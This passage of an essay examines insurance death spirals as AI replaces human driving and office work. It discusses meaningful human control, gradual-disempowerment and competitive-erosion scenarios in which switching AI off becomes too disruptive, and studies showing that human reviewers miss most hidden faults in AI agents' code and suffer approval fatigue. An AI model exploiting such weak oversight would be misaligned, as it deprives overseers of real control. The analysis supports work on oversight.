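Castro and colleagues offer a more hopeful result about a different kind of spiral. In their model, people use AI for work such as writing, and each wants a result that suits their own taste. They can accept the AI's standard output, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the work themselves with a fixed amount of effort. Many settle for something near the standard output, so everyone's work becomes more alike. The next AI is trained on that work and is harder to steer towards unusual tastes. Castro and colleagues call this a death spiral, though it reduces variety rather than raising premiums.

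In the model, variety provably never falls to zero if people can do the work themselves at a finite cost. As the AI's output becomes more uniform, the people with the most unusual tastes stop using it. Their own work then goes into the training data, and the next AI serves unusual tastes better. In the simulations, these people then start using AI again, variety begins to fall, and the cycle repeats.

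In Castro and colleagues' result, opting out slows the spiral because it brings back the variety that AI had been losing. In an insurance spiral, low-risk people who opt out make the pool worse. If driving worked as in Castro and colleagues' result, people would go back to driving themselves whenever driverless taxis became too expensive or unpleasant.

But people in the model can return to manual work at any time without retraining, so *R* is zero. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that if the most unusual users lose some of their skills, doing the work themselves becomes harder and the brake weakens. In one simulation, the difficulty of manual work rose steeply with how unusual a person's tastes were. The people with the most unusual tastes then never stopped using AI, and variety settled at the lowest point of the usual cycle.

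A small group may be enough to preserve variety if the next AI is trained on its work. In another simulation, adding work from the most unusual 1 percent of people to the training data preserved far more variety than adding work from the most ordinary 50 percent.

### Costly or impossible?

Reversal is impossible only if no price would bring people back; otherwise it is costly. Even the person in the table who has been away for eight years would return to driving if a subsidy made it more than $300 cheaper than AI.

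An individual may be unable to take work back because no insurer will cover them at any price, as with the applicants Hendren studied, or because nobody sells a car with a steering wheel. A society has more options, because manufacturers can fit steering wheels again and governments can require insurers to cover human drivers. Rebuilding a skill would take longer if the last instructors had retired, but people could still learn from manuals, recordings and perhaps AI itself.

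People might be able to return even to share trading. Retraining couldn't make a person fast enough for the London races, but an exchange could change its rules so that a moment's delay no longer mattered. Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent auctions until 2020, and auctions held further apart would give human dealers time to respond.

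## Would people lose meaningful control?

Whether people would lose control along with the work depends on what control means. People who give up driving no longer steer, but voters can still decide where driverless cars may go, and engineers can still change how the cars drive.

### What counts as control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

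The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The paper's example is image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A driverless car that stopped for painted crossings, whether or not anyone was on them, would have the same fault, though it would look safe until someone crossed elsewhere.

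The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no single person understands both things.

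Neither condition requires a person at the controls. The relevant reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a driverless car to follow the public traffic rules, not each owner's reading of them. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, even if nothing happens until they press it.

People could lose three separate roles: performing a task, supervising the AI that performs it, and deciding collectively how AI is used. A motorist who switches to driverless taxis loses only the first. Waymo's staff supervise the software, and the passenger can still vote for stricter rules.

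A driver using Tesla's supervised software still has to supervise it, but may do so badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say designers have to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. A car whose bored driver has stopped watching the road could be under less meaningful control than an empty driverless car.

### From doing less to deciding less

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put forward the theory of gradual disempowerment, which says that people would eventually lose their collective influence if they lost the work. As *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* summarizes it, economies and states serve people largely because they need them, so they will probably serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a strike works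 because the employer needs the strikers. Both kinds of influence would weaken if AI did the work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to spread without any AI having to seize power. People lose their wages and their part in economic decisions, AI produces more and more of the culture they consume, and governments come to depend on efficient AI bureaucracies that citizens can hardly influence.

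In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a scenario in which competition erodes human control in a similar way. Companies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do. As AI speeds up business, people can't follow what is happening, so companies need more AI to keep pace. AI writes emails at first and later runs supply chains. Eventually, switching it off would be too disruptive, as with a power grid. Armies face the same pressure because one without AI would lose to one with it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that each decision along the way seems sensible because it saves time or money. They offer no data on how far this process has gone.

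People can also lose influence while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes how more efficient teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. The study treats deferring to AI as harmful only when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own.

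None of these arguments depends on adverse selection. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario, companies switch because AI is cheaper or faster, which is the relative price effect. Adverse selection could make matters worse by pushing out people like the careful drivers in Case A. Regulators might then take the remaining human drivers' crash record as evidence that people in general shouldn't be trusted to drive.

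Private driving fits the theory poorly because hardly anyone's political influence depends on driving their own car. Paid work fits much better, but insurers' new AI exclusions currently give firms a reason to keep people doing office work.

### A harm that no premium covers

An insurance premium includes the cost of a harm only if someone can make a claim for it. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, so the expected cost of such crashes goes into the price of insuring the car. But if people in general have slightly less influence than they did last year, nobody can sue over it, because there is no accident, no obvious defendant and no agreed way to value the loss.

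People could hand over more work to AI than they would want to as a group. Suppose a million people can each save $400 a year by giving a task to AI, but each handover reduces every person's influence by an amount they value at a twentieth of a cent a year. Each person gains $400 by switching and loses almost nothing from their own switch, so everyone switches. Each person then saves $400 a year but loses influence worth $500. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who didn't make it.

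The result depends on an invented value for the influence each person loses. If that value were only $300, everyone would be better off after the switch. If AI served people better than existing institutions do, the unpriced effect might be a benefit. There seems to be no published estimate of its size.

Trout and colleagues recognise that ordinary insurance can't cover the most extreme AI risks, including loss of control. They suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. These could pay for damage after a disaster, but people might lose influence gradually, without any event that triggers a payment, and money would not restore that influence.

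### Replies to the theory

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of the theory, argues that people could stop earning wages and still be rich. Some would own the companies and computers that AI runs on, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still choose which culture to buy. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries would also have strong reasons to avoid losing power, and there are few enough of them to cooperate.

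The critic thinks extreme concentration of power among a few people is more likely than everyone losing power. If AI developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what people want, the critic guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it doesn't show that most people would keep it. People without capital would depend on taxes and public payments. They would need political influence to secure those, and the dispute is about whether they would still have that influence.

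The critic also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account partly supports this. An AI that responded to citizens' reasons better than an official did would better meet the account's tracking condition, but someone would still have to understand the system and accept responsibility for it.

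Another reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. But the longer they wait, the harder it may be to take work back, because skills and training would disappear.

Jedlička objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it. A forecast that includes no serious opposition or conflict is therefore hard to believe.

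The history of insurance gives this objection some support. Australia's government acted to reverse the decline in private health cover, but only after about 15 years. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong resistance to AI would be. Lock-in and emotional attachment, which are also among the social forces Jedlička says could shape the outcome, could just as easily speed up a handover.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. People still have all three in the case of driving. A state could ban driverless taxis tomorrow, and people would get to work in ordinary cars. If no ordinary cars or human drivers were left, the state would have the same legal power but could hardly use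 it without leaving many people unable to get to work.

### Do insurers insist on human approval?

Insurers could slow the handover by refusing to cover AI decisions that nobody has approved. No published policy appears to require a named person to approve each AI decision, but some policies and claims practices push firms toward this.

Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly rejecting claims under technology companies' professional liability policies when, for example, an AI has promised a customer a refund that the contract doesn't allow. The insurers cite clauses that exclude "unvetted" machine-learning decisions. Cover for copyright and libel claims often assumes that a person wrote the material and someone reviewed it. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* warns that general liability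 wording also assumes a human decision-maker, so it may not clearly cover a system that acted without direct human input.

A firm may therefore need human review to be sure of its cover, even if its policy never uses the phrase. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* adds that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and application questions as well as exclusions. If a firm told its insurer that staff checked every AI output, it could face a dispute over a claim caused by an output nobody had checked.

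Some of the pressure for human oversight comes from advice to companies. Riedenstein's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2025) describes business advisers who tell companies to keep people in control of high-impact decisions in case insurers withdraw. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) puts human oversight first in its list of controls.

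The most explicit rule on human approval comes from an AI developer, Anthropic. According to Armilla AI's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers*, the company updated its usage policy to require a qualified professional to review AI output before it became final in high-risk uses such as law, finance and insurance decisions. Breaking that rule would breach Anthropic's terms, but whether an insurer would pay a claim is a separate question.

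Trout and colleagues propose that insurers ask whether an AI recommends actions or carries them out, how often staff override it, who is in charge of AI risk, and what powers that person has. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that the price of professional liability cover may come to reflect how well a firm governs its use of AI. Under these proposals, a named person might be responsible for the whole system without approving each decision.

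Riedenstein cites cyber insurance as a precedent. Insurers' worries about hacking in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. However, an insurer can check fairly easily whether a company has switched on a login system, while it is much harder to check whether an employee is paying attention.

### How well do people check AI's work?

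Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed a set of automatic tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it contained a hidden fault but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

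The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with recorded results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 unfixed cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If they had been approving code for an insurer, they would have confidently signed off on most of the faulty programs.

Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This supports the idea that losing the first kind of control weakens the second, because people who no longer learn to program would probably be worse at supervising an AI that programs.

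Participants also did better after a reminder that the AI could fail. They fixed 28 percent of hidden faults in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs performed, though practice may explain some of the improvement. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

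Reviewers at work might do worse than those in the study, where a third of the tasks contained a hidden fault. An AI reliable enough to insure would make far fewer mistakes, so its reviewers could approve hundreds of correct decisions in a row and stop looking closely. But an employee whose job depended on catching errors might try harder than a volunteer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

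Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen designed to show a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Reviewers who keep approving requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them closely. Reviewers also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. The paper is a position paper based on other people's research, so it doesn't measure how quickly the decline happens.

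The volume of work adds to the difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden fault, including time to fix it, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. At 10.8 minutes each, one person could handle about 44 such tasks in an eight-hour day. If an agent produced 1,000 a day, reviewing them at that rate would take about 23 people, and a single reviewer would have only 29 seconds for each.

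*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that a record of accepted and rejected outputs can't show whether the reviewer examined them or approved them automatically. Override rates are only slightly more informative, since a rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading its work. An insurer could learn more by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

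Human approval is real control only when the reviewer has the skill, time and authority to stop the AI. Otherwise, it can separate responsibility from understanding, a gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe in the military. The employee who signs accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, and the AI company, which understands the software's limits, leaves most of the liability to its customers.

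### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose checking an AI decision costs $20 in staff time, one decision in 100 contains a hidden error, and reviewers catch 39 percent of these errors, as in the programming study. If an error costs $1,000, the expected loss without checking is $10 per decision, and checking prevents $3.90 of it. If an error costs $10,000, checking prevents $39 of expected loss per decision. Checking pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $5,100.

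An insurer might demand checks that cost more than they save, because the customer pays for the staff time while the insurer benefits from the lower claims. Competition would limit this. In the $1,000 case, a rival could drop the requirement, charge $3.90 more per decision, and still leave the customer $16.10 better off. Human approval would then remain in high-stakes work but disappear from routine work.

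If loss data showed that human review didn't reduce claims, a rival insurer could drop the clause requiring it without raising its premium. Trout and colleagues want discounts for safeguards to depend on how well the safeguards work, so ineffective human review would earn no discount under their proposal. They mention that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. If reviewers often overturned correct decisions, insurers might charge more when people were involved.

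Insurers could reach this conclusion by mistake, though. Firms are likely to assign reviewers to their riskiest decisions, so reviewed decisions might produce as many claims as unreviewed ones even if the reviewers were preventing many losses. To judge the effect of review fairly, insurers would need to compare similar decisions with and without it.

Ordinary claims data also might not show the value of human review when a faulty model makes the same mistake for thousands of customers, because one reviewer who spotted the mistake could warn everyone else. If each reviewer had a 39 percent chance of spotting it, and their chances were independent, ten reviewers would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But reviewers tend to miss the same things. Participants also fixed the hidden fault in the hardest programming task only 8 percent of the time, and at that rate all ten reviewers would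 miss it 43 percent of the time, even if their chances were independent. An insurer worried about such faults might keep some human review even if it rarely prevented an ordinary claim, but it would need few reviewers, because they would only have to check a small sample of decisions.

Claims data would not show whether human approval affects people's collective influence either. Even if it helped keep people in charge of important institutions, an insurer would save nothing by paying for it. But the law can require oversight for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act demands effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so firms using such systems in Europe would still need people to supervise them even if insurers no longer required it.

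## What could keep human participation affordable, and at what cost?

Employers and governments have kept threatened insurance pools from collapsing mostly by paying part of the premium or by penalising people who leave. Similar measures could keep people driving, or doing other risky work, after AI became cheaper. But someone would have to pay for them, and where people are more dangerous than AI, they would also lead to more injuries and deaths.

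### Paying a share of every premium

While Harvard's generous plan was collapsing, Massachusetts offered its public employees a similar choice and kept its generous plan. The state's Group Insurance Commission covered about 133,000 employees and their families, and paid 90 percent of the premium for whichever plan an employee chose (85 percent from 1995). Cutler and Zeckhauser report that a family premium was about $2,500 a year higher in the generous plan than in an HMO, but the employee paid only about $600 more. The generous plan had about 30 percent of enrolment in the early 1990s and still had 27 percent in 1997.

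In the earlier example, people valued a generous plan at 50 cents for each dollar of expected spending, and everyone left it because its premium was at least $5,000 higher than the other plan's. If the employer paid 80 percent of either premium, employees would pay only a fifth of that difference, and about 80 percent of them would choose the generous plan.

The subsidy slowed adverse selection in Massachusetts but did not end it. About 2 percent of the generous plan's members moved to an HMO each year, and before leaving they had cost about a third less than the average member. The subsidy may not be the only reason the plan survived, because the Commission also cut the plan's costs directly. For example, it hired a specialist company to manage mental health care, and spending on that care fell from $25 million to $10 million a year.

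Proportional subsidies also weaken competition. If an insurer raises its premium by $1 and the employer pays 90 percent, the employee pays only 10 cents more and has little reason to switch. Between 1994 and 1996, HMO premiums fell 9.7 percent a year at Harvard and 2.9 percent at the Commission, although many of the same HMOs served both. Cutler and Zeckhauser therefore don't recommend this kind of subsidy, even though it prevented a collapse.

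A modest subsidy would keep careful drivers in the human pool in Case A. Everyone there paid $1,000 to drive or $400 for AI, and careful drivers left because driving cost $600 more but was worth only $500 to them. If the government paid 20 percent of either bill, the difference would fall to $480 and they would stay. This would cost $200 per driver. A flat payment of just over $100 to each human driver would also work, at about half the cost.

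### Penalties for leaving

A mandate keeps low risks in a pool by making them pay a penalty if they leave. In the earlier example where expected losses ranged from $0 to $1,000 and people would pay $100 more than their own, only a fifth of the population stayed insured. A penalty for going uninsured would change the outcome like this:

| Penalty | Share of people insured | Premium |
|---|---|---|
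| $0 | 20% | $900 |
| $100 | 40% | $800 |
| $200 | 60% | $700 |
| $300 | 80% | $600 |
| $400 | 100% | $500 |

The premium falls because each increase in the penalty brings in people who are cheaper to insure. A $400 subsidy for everyone who bought insurance would have the same effect on enrolment, and buyers would pay $100 after the subsidy, $800 less than before. Geruso and Layton point out that a subsidy in an adversely selected market can lower prices by more than its own amount. Penalties need less public money, but they are unpopular and hard to enforce. If either the penalty or the subsidy is too large, it can push people to buy insurance that is worth less to them than it costs to provide.

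Massachusetts introduced a tax penalty for people without health insurance before the Affordable Care Act did so nationally. Geruso and Layton report that Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015) estimated the benefit in Massachusetts at 4.1 percent per person, or $51.1 million a year in total. That estimate assumes the policies on sale stayed the same, so it would not include the effect of any change in what they covered.

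New York had community rating without such a penalty. Buchmueller and DiNardo found no death spiral there up to 1996, but by 2013 only 17,000 people were enrolled in the state's individual market, while 2.1 million were uninsured. Geruso and Layton call this almost a complete death spiral. We can't tell from these figures how much of the decline was due to selection, but the market clearly did not stabilize at a healthy size.

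The Affordable Care Act's insurance markets survived after the national penalty for being uninsured fell to zero in 2019. Premiums were fairly flat for several years, and enrolment grew quickly once the government enlarged the subsidies. A penalty may therefore be unnecessary if subsidies are generous enough.

A mandate for driving would have to take a different form, because the existing requirement to buy liability insurance doesn't stop anyone from giving up driving. The equivalent of the penalty would be a fee for using AI. In Case A, a fee of just over $100 would keep the careful drivers in the pool as effectively as a subsidy of the same size. It would also keep the careless drivers on the road, even though their switch to AI was worthwhile.

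### What happened when subsidies shrank

The enlarged subsidies expired at the end of 2025. Enrollees' average premium payments then rose by 58 percent, according to figures from the health research nonprofit KFF reported in Medical Economics (2026). KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) puts enrolment at 19.2 million in February 2026, down 13 percent from 22.1 million in 2025.

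This was mainly a relative price effect, because people left when their subsidies shrank, but a selection effect followed. KFF's *ACA Insurers Are Raising Premiums by an Estimated 26%* found that insurers had added about 4 percentage points to their 2026 premiums because they expected healthier people to leave, so part of the spiral happened before the claims came in. *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027* (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026) puts the median premium increase for 2026 at 20 percent, so selection explains roughly a fifth of it. Rising health care prices were a bigger cause.

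If the loss of 13 percent of members raised the average cost by 4 percent, the people who left must have cost about a quarter less than average. That is close to the 20 percent difference at Harvard. But *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the government attributes the fall in enrolment to a crackdown on fraud. "Phantom" members, whom brokers signed up without their knowledge, would rarely make claims, so removing them would raise the average cost even if no healthy person had decided to leave.

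The decline has continued but has not become a collapse. Insurers expect the sicker pool to add another 4 points to premiums in 2027. A KFF analyst told Axios, in *Obamacare premiums set for another double-digit jump* (2026), that the market was "holding strong" for now. KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment* gives an average increase of 13 percent in benchmark premiums, and KFF expects more insurers to leave some states. Gaba's *Colorado* (2026) reports that sign-ups there in early December were 12 percent lower than a year earlier, but Colorado had changed its automatic renewals and enrolment was still open.

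The remaining subsidies rise with the price of a benchmark plan, which protects most members from the spiral. When premiums rise, the government pays much of the increase for subsidized members, so they have less reason to leave. The consumer guide *health insurance premium increases for 2027* says that 87 percent of enrollees qualified for a subsidy during sign-up for 2026. The average subsidy rose from $550 to $650 a month in 2026, even though the enlarged subsidies had ended.

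State support may have helped too. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) found that enrolment fell by 6 percent in state-run markets and by 15 percent in the federal market. Some of the states that run their own markets partly replaced the lost subsidies. New Mexico was the only state where enrolment did not fall. States with their own markets also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

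A similar subsidy for human drivers would rise whenever their premiums did. It would stop the spiral for anyone who received it, but the government's bill would grow as the pool became riskier. Insurers would also have less reason to keep prices down, since research cited by Geruso and Layton shows that they have an incentive to raise their prices when subsidies depend on those prices.

Paying only the people most likely to leave would be cheaper. In Massachusetts, younger people were about twice as sensitive to the price of health insurance as older people, so Geruso and Layton suggest directing subsidies to them. For driving, the best people to subsidize might be those who drive very little, but insurers could keep many of them without a subsidy by charging per mile.

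### Moving money between insurers

Risk adjustment moves money between insurers without moving their customers. Insurers whose customers are unusually healthy pay into a fund that compensates insurers whose customers are unusually sick. Each insurer can then charge a premium that reflects how efficiently it provides care rather than how healthy its customers are.

The payments depend on predicting each customer's costs. Cutler and Zeckhauser estimated in 1998 that the methods of the time achieved between 20 and 50 percent of what perfect risk adjustment would. Insurers can also inflate the payments they receive by recording more illnesses for their customers.

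Under reinsurance, a central fund financed by a tax on all premiums might pay each person's medical costs above $25,000 a year. In Massachusetts, this would have done little to narrow the cost difference between the generous plan and the HMOs, because spending above that level explained only 8 percent of the difference. Two thirds came from each person's first $5,000 of spending. Reinsurance also gives insurers less reason to control the bills that the fund pays.

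Risk adjustment could protect an insurer whose human drivers were riskier than its rivals' drivers. It could not lower the average cost of human driving, so it would not help if careful drivers at every insurer switched to AI. Reinsurance would help small pools by making their losses more predictable. To make human driving cheaper overall, either scheme would need money from outside the human pool, most obviously from AI users.

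### Drivers whom nobody wants to insure

Some people, like the rejected applicants Hendren studied, can't find an insurer at any price. American states already make sure that drivers in this position can buy the liability cover they need. Most states assign these drivers to insurers in proportion to market share, and the insurers have to accept them.

If the price for these drivers is too low to cover their claims, other customers make up the difference. Suppose 100 of them each cost $3,000 to insure but pay only $2,000. The shortfall is $100,000, or $10 each for 10,000 ordinary drivers. If only 500 ordinary drivers remained, each would pay an extra $200, so more of them might leave. An insurer of last resort can guarantee that cover is available, but without outside money it can't keep that cover affordable as the pool shrinks.

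California's closed-block rule, which Frech and Smith describe, relies on customers in open plans in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 people in a closed block cost $3,000 each, and 9,000 in an open plan cost $1,000 each. If their costs were pooled, everyone would pay $1,200. The open plan's members would be paying $200 extra, so they might move to a rival with no closed block to support.

A car insurer that stopped accepting new human drivers might, like Prudential, have no suitable plan open to new customers. Its only growing product could be insurance for AI-driven cars, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was similar enough to insurance for human drivers for the two to share a price.

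### One price for people and AI

Suppose 20 people drive themselves, with an expected loss of $1,000 each, and 80 use AI, with an expected loss of $400 each. If everyone pays the same price, it must be $520 to cover the expected losses. Each human driver then pays $480 less than their own expected loss, and each AI user pays $120 more. The expected cost of crashes is still $52,000 in total, so the shared price only transfers $9,600 from AI users to human drivers.

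Each AI user pays less to subsidize human drivers as human driving becomes rarer. With 5 human drivers and 95 AI users, the shared price is $430, and each AI user pays $30 extra. A small group of human drivers could therefore keep driving at little cost to everyone else, as long as AI users stayed in the pool.

But AI operators could save money by leaving the pool and covering their own crashes, which would cost them $400 per car instead of $520. If half of the 80 AI-driven cars left, the price for everyone still in the pool would rise to $600, giving the remaining AI operators a stronger reason to leave. Once they had all left, human drivers would be back to paying $1,000. The shared pool would have collapsed in an ordinary death spiral, with the AI-driven cars as the low-risk members.

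Large operators are well placed to do this, and Waymo's fleet is already outside the pool of private motorists. A company can also insure its own risks through a captive, an insurer that it owns. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced AI that would bar captives owned by a single company. That proposal concerns catastrophes and is meant to make developers more careful, but a shared price for driving would need a similar ban, and also a ban on covering losses from company funds.

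A tax would be simpler. The government could charge $120 for each AI-driven car and pay $480 to each human driver, which would have the same effect as the shared price, no matter who insured the cars. Operators could avoid the tax only by running fewer cars. Office work would be harder to tax this way, because a firm could use an AI system in another country.

### Making AI pay for more of the harm it causes

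A subsidy makes human work look cheaper than it is, but raising the price of AI can make prices more accurate if AI users don't currently pay for all the harm they cause.

Strict liability is one way to do this. Under ordinary negligence law, someone injured in a crash must show that the other side failed to take reasonable care. Some crashes happen even when everyone is careful, and the injured person may then get nothing. Strict liability would make the AI's operator or developer pay anyway. Weil and colleagues recommend it for some AI harms, along with compulsory insurance for some uses and higher punitive damages to deter catastrophes too large to insure. But they suggest lighter rules for technology that is demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars. Their reforms could raise the price of AI in office work and lower it in driving.

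Even a rule that made Waymo compensate everyone in every crash, including crashes that other drivers caused, might not make it more expensive to insure than a human driver. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. If human drivers are to blame for about half of their crashes, they pay for about 2 per million miles. Waymo would still pay for fewer crashes, and would pay less in total if each crash cost about the same.

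Compulsory insurance matters more for companies that might cause a loss larger than they could pay. Suppose an AI company has $1 billion and each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. If it had to insure the full amount, its premium would be at least $50 million a year, and its customers would pay more. Trout argues that insurers can also make such companies safer by inspecting them and setting conditions, but acknowledges that insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers.

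Governments could also charge for harms that nobody can claim for, such as the loss of collective influence. In the earlier example, where each handover saved one person $400 but cost everyone a combined $500 in lost influence, a $500 charge would stop people from switching. But nobody knows how large the actual charge should be.

A consistent government would apply the same principle to people. Car insurance pays claims only up to a limit, and a payment after a death may be much smaller than the value most people place on a life. Premiums therefore leave out some of the harm that human drivers cause, and correcting both prices could make human driving less affordable.

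### The cost in injuries and lives

The main objection to protecting human driving is that more people would get hurt. Suppose subsidies kept people driving a million cars that driverless cars would otherwise have replaced, and each car covered 10,000 miles a year. At the rates in the IIHS study, the human drivers would be involved in about 40,600 crashes a year serious enough to report to the police, compared with about 12,800 for Waymo's cars. The claims study by Swiss Re and Waymo implies about 9,900 injury claims a year against the human drivers and 800 against the driverless cars. The subsidies would therefore lead to about 28,000 more crashes and 9,000 more injury claims a year.

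They would also lead to more deaths. Weil and colleagues put road deaths in the United States at about 40,000 a year, or roughly 138 for every million vehicles. If driverless cars prevented 80 percent of these deaths, in line with their record on injury crashes, having people drive a million cars instead would lead to about 110 more deaths a year. If they prevented only 40 percent, the number would be about 55.

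These estimates are rough because Waymo's record comes from a few cities, while the national figures include fast rural roads. Nobody has enough driverless miles on those roads to measure how many deaths the technology would prevent there.

Even so, a broad subsidy would be hard to justify if the higher estimate were right. Suppose driving is worth $500 a year to each of the million drivers, as it is to careful drivers in Case A. Their total gain is $500 million, or about $4.5 million for each of the 110 deaths, before counting injuries. American regulators usually value a life at more than twice that when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Some of those killed would be drivers who had accepted the risk, but others would be passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars.

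This objection applies only where AI is safer. Nobody has shown that AI makes fewer costly mistakes than accountants or lawyers do on similar work, so protecting people's jobs in those fields is not known to reduce safety, though it may make the work more expensive.

### Protecting fewer people, or safer ones

A government that wanted people to be able to take work back could pay for a reserve of people to keep doing it, rather than keeping everyone in practice. Suppose a region with a million cars wanted 50,000 people to keep driving in case a software fault stopped its driverless fleet. If they drove as much as other people and were no safer, the reserve would cause between three and six additional deaths a year, compared with 55 to 110 if everyone kept driving. They could do some of their practice in simulators or on closed tracks, where they would endanger nobody else.

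The reserve would also be cheaper, at $15 million if training costs $300 a year for each person, compared with just over $100 million to pay a million drivers the subsidy that Case A requires. The reserve would need cars with steering wheels, and its drivers would need enough practice to stay competent, although researchers don't yet know how much that is.

It would not satisfy people who want to drive. For them, a better answer is to test drivers regularly and charge each one for their own risk. In Case A, the careful drivers would then keep driving and the careless ones would switch to AI, without any subsidy. A driver who crashes a quarter as often as average already crashes about as rarely as Waymo, so letting that person drive would reduce safety little, if at all.

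Individual pricing would require drivers to accept monitoring, which many dislike. Their premiums could also jump if their eyesight or reactions got worse, which Geruso and Layton call reclassification risk. They cite research suggesting that in health insurance, the benefit of protecting people from this risk may outweigh the harm from adverse selection. The case for such protection is weaker in driving, because a driver with failing eyesight endangers other people and could still get around in a driverless car.

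That doesn't help someone whom driverless cars can't serve, such as a farmer who has to tow a trailer. Subsidizing only these people would cost much less than subsidizing every driver, and it would add few crashes, because most of these people would have to keep driving anyway.
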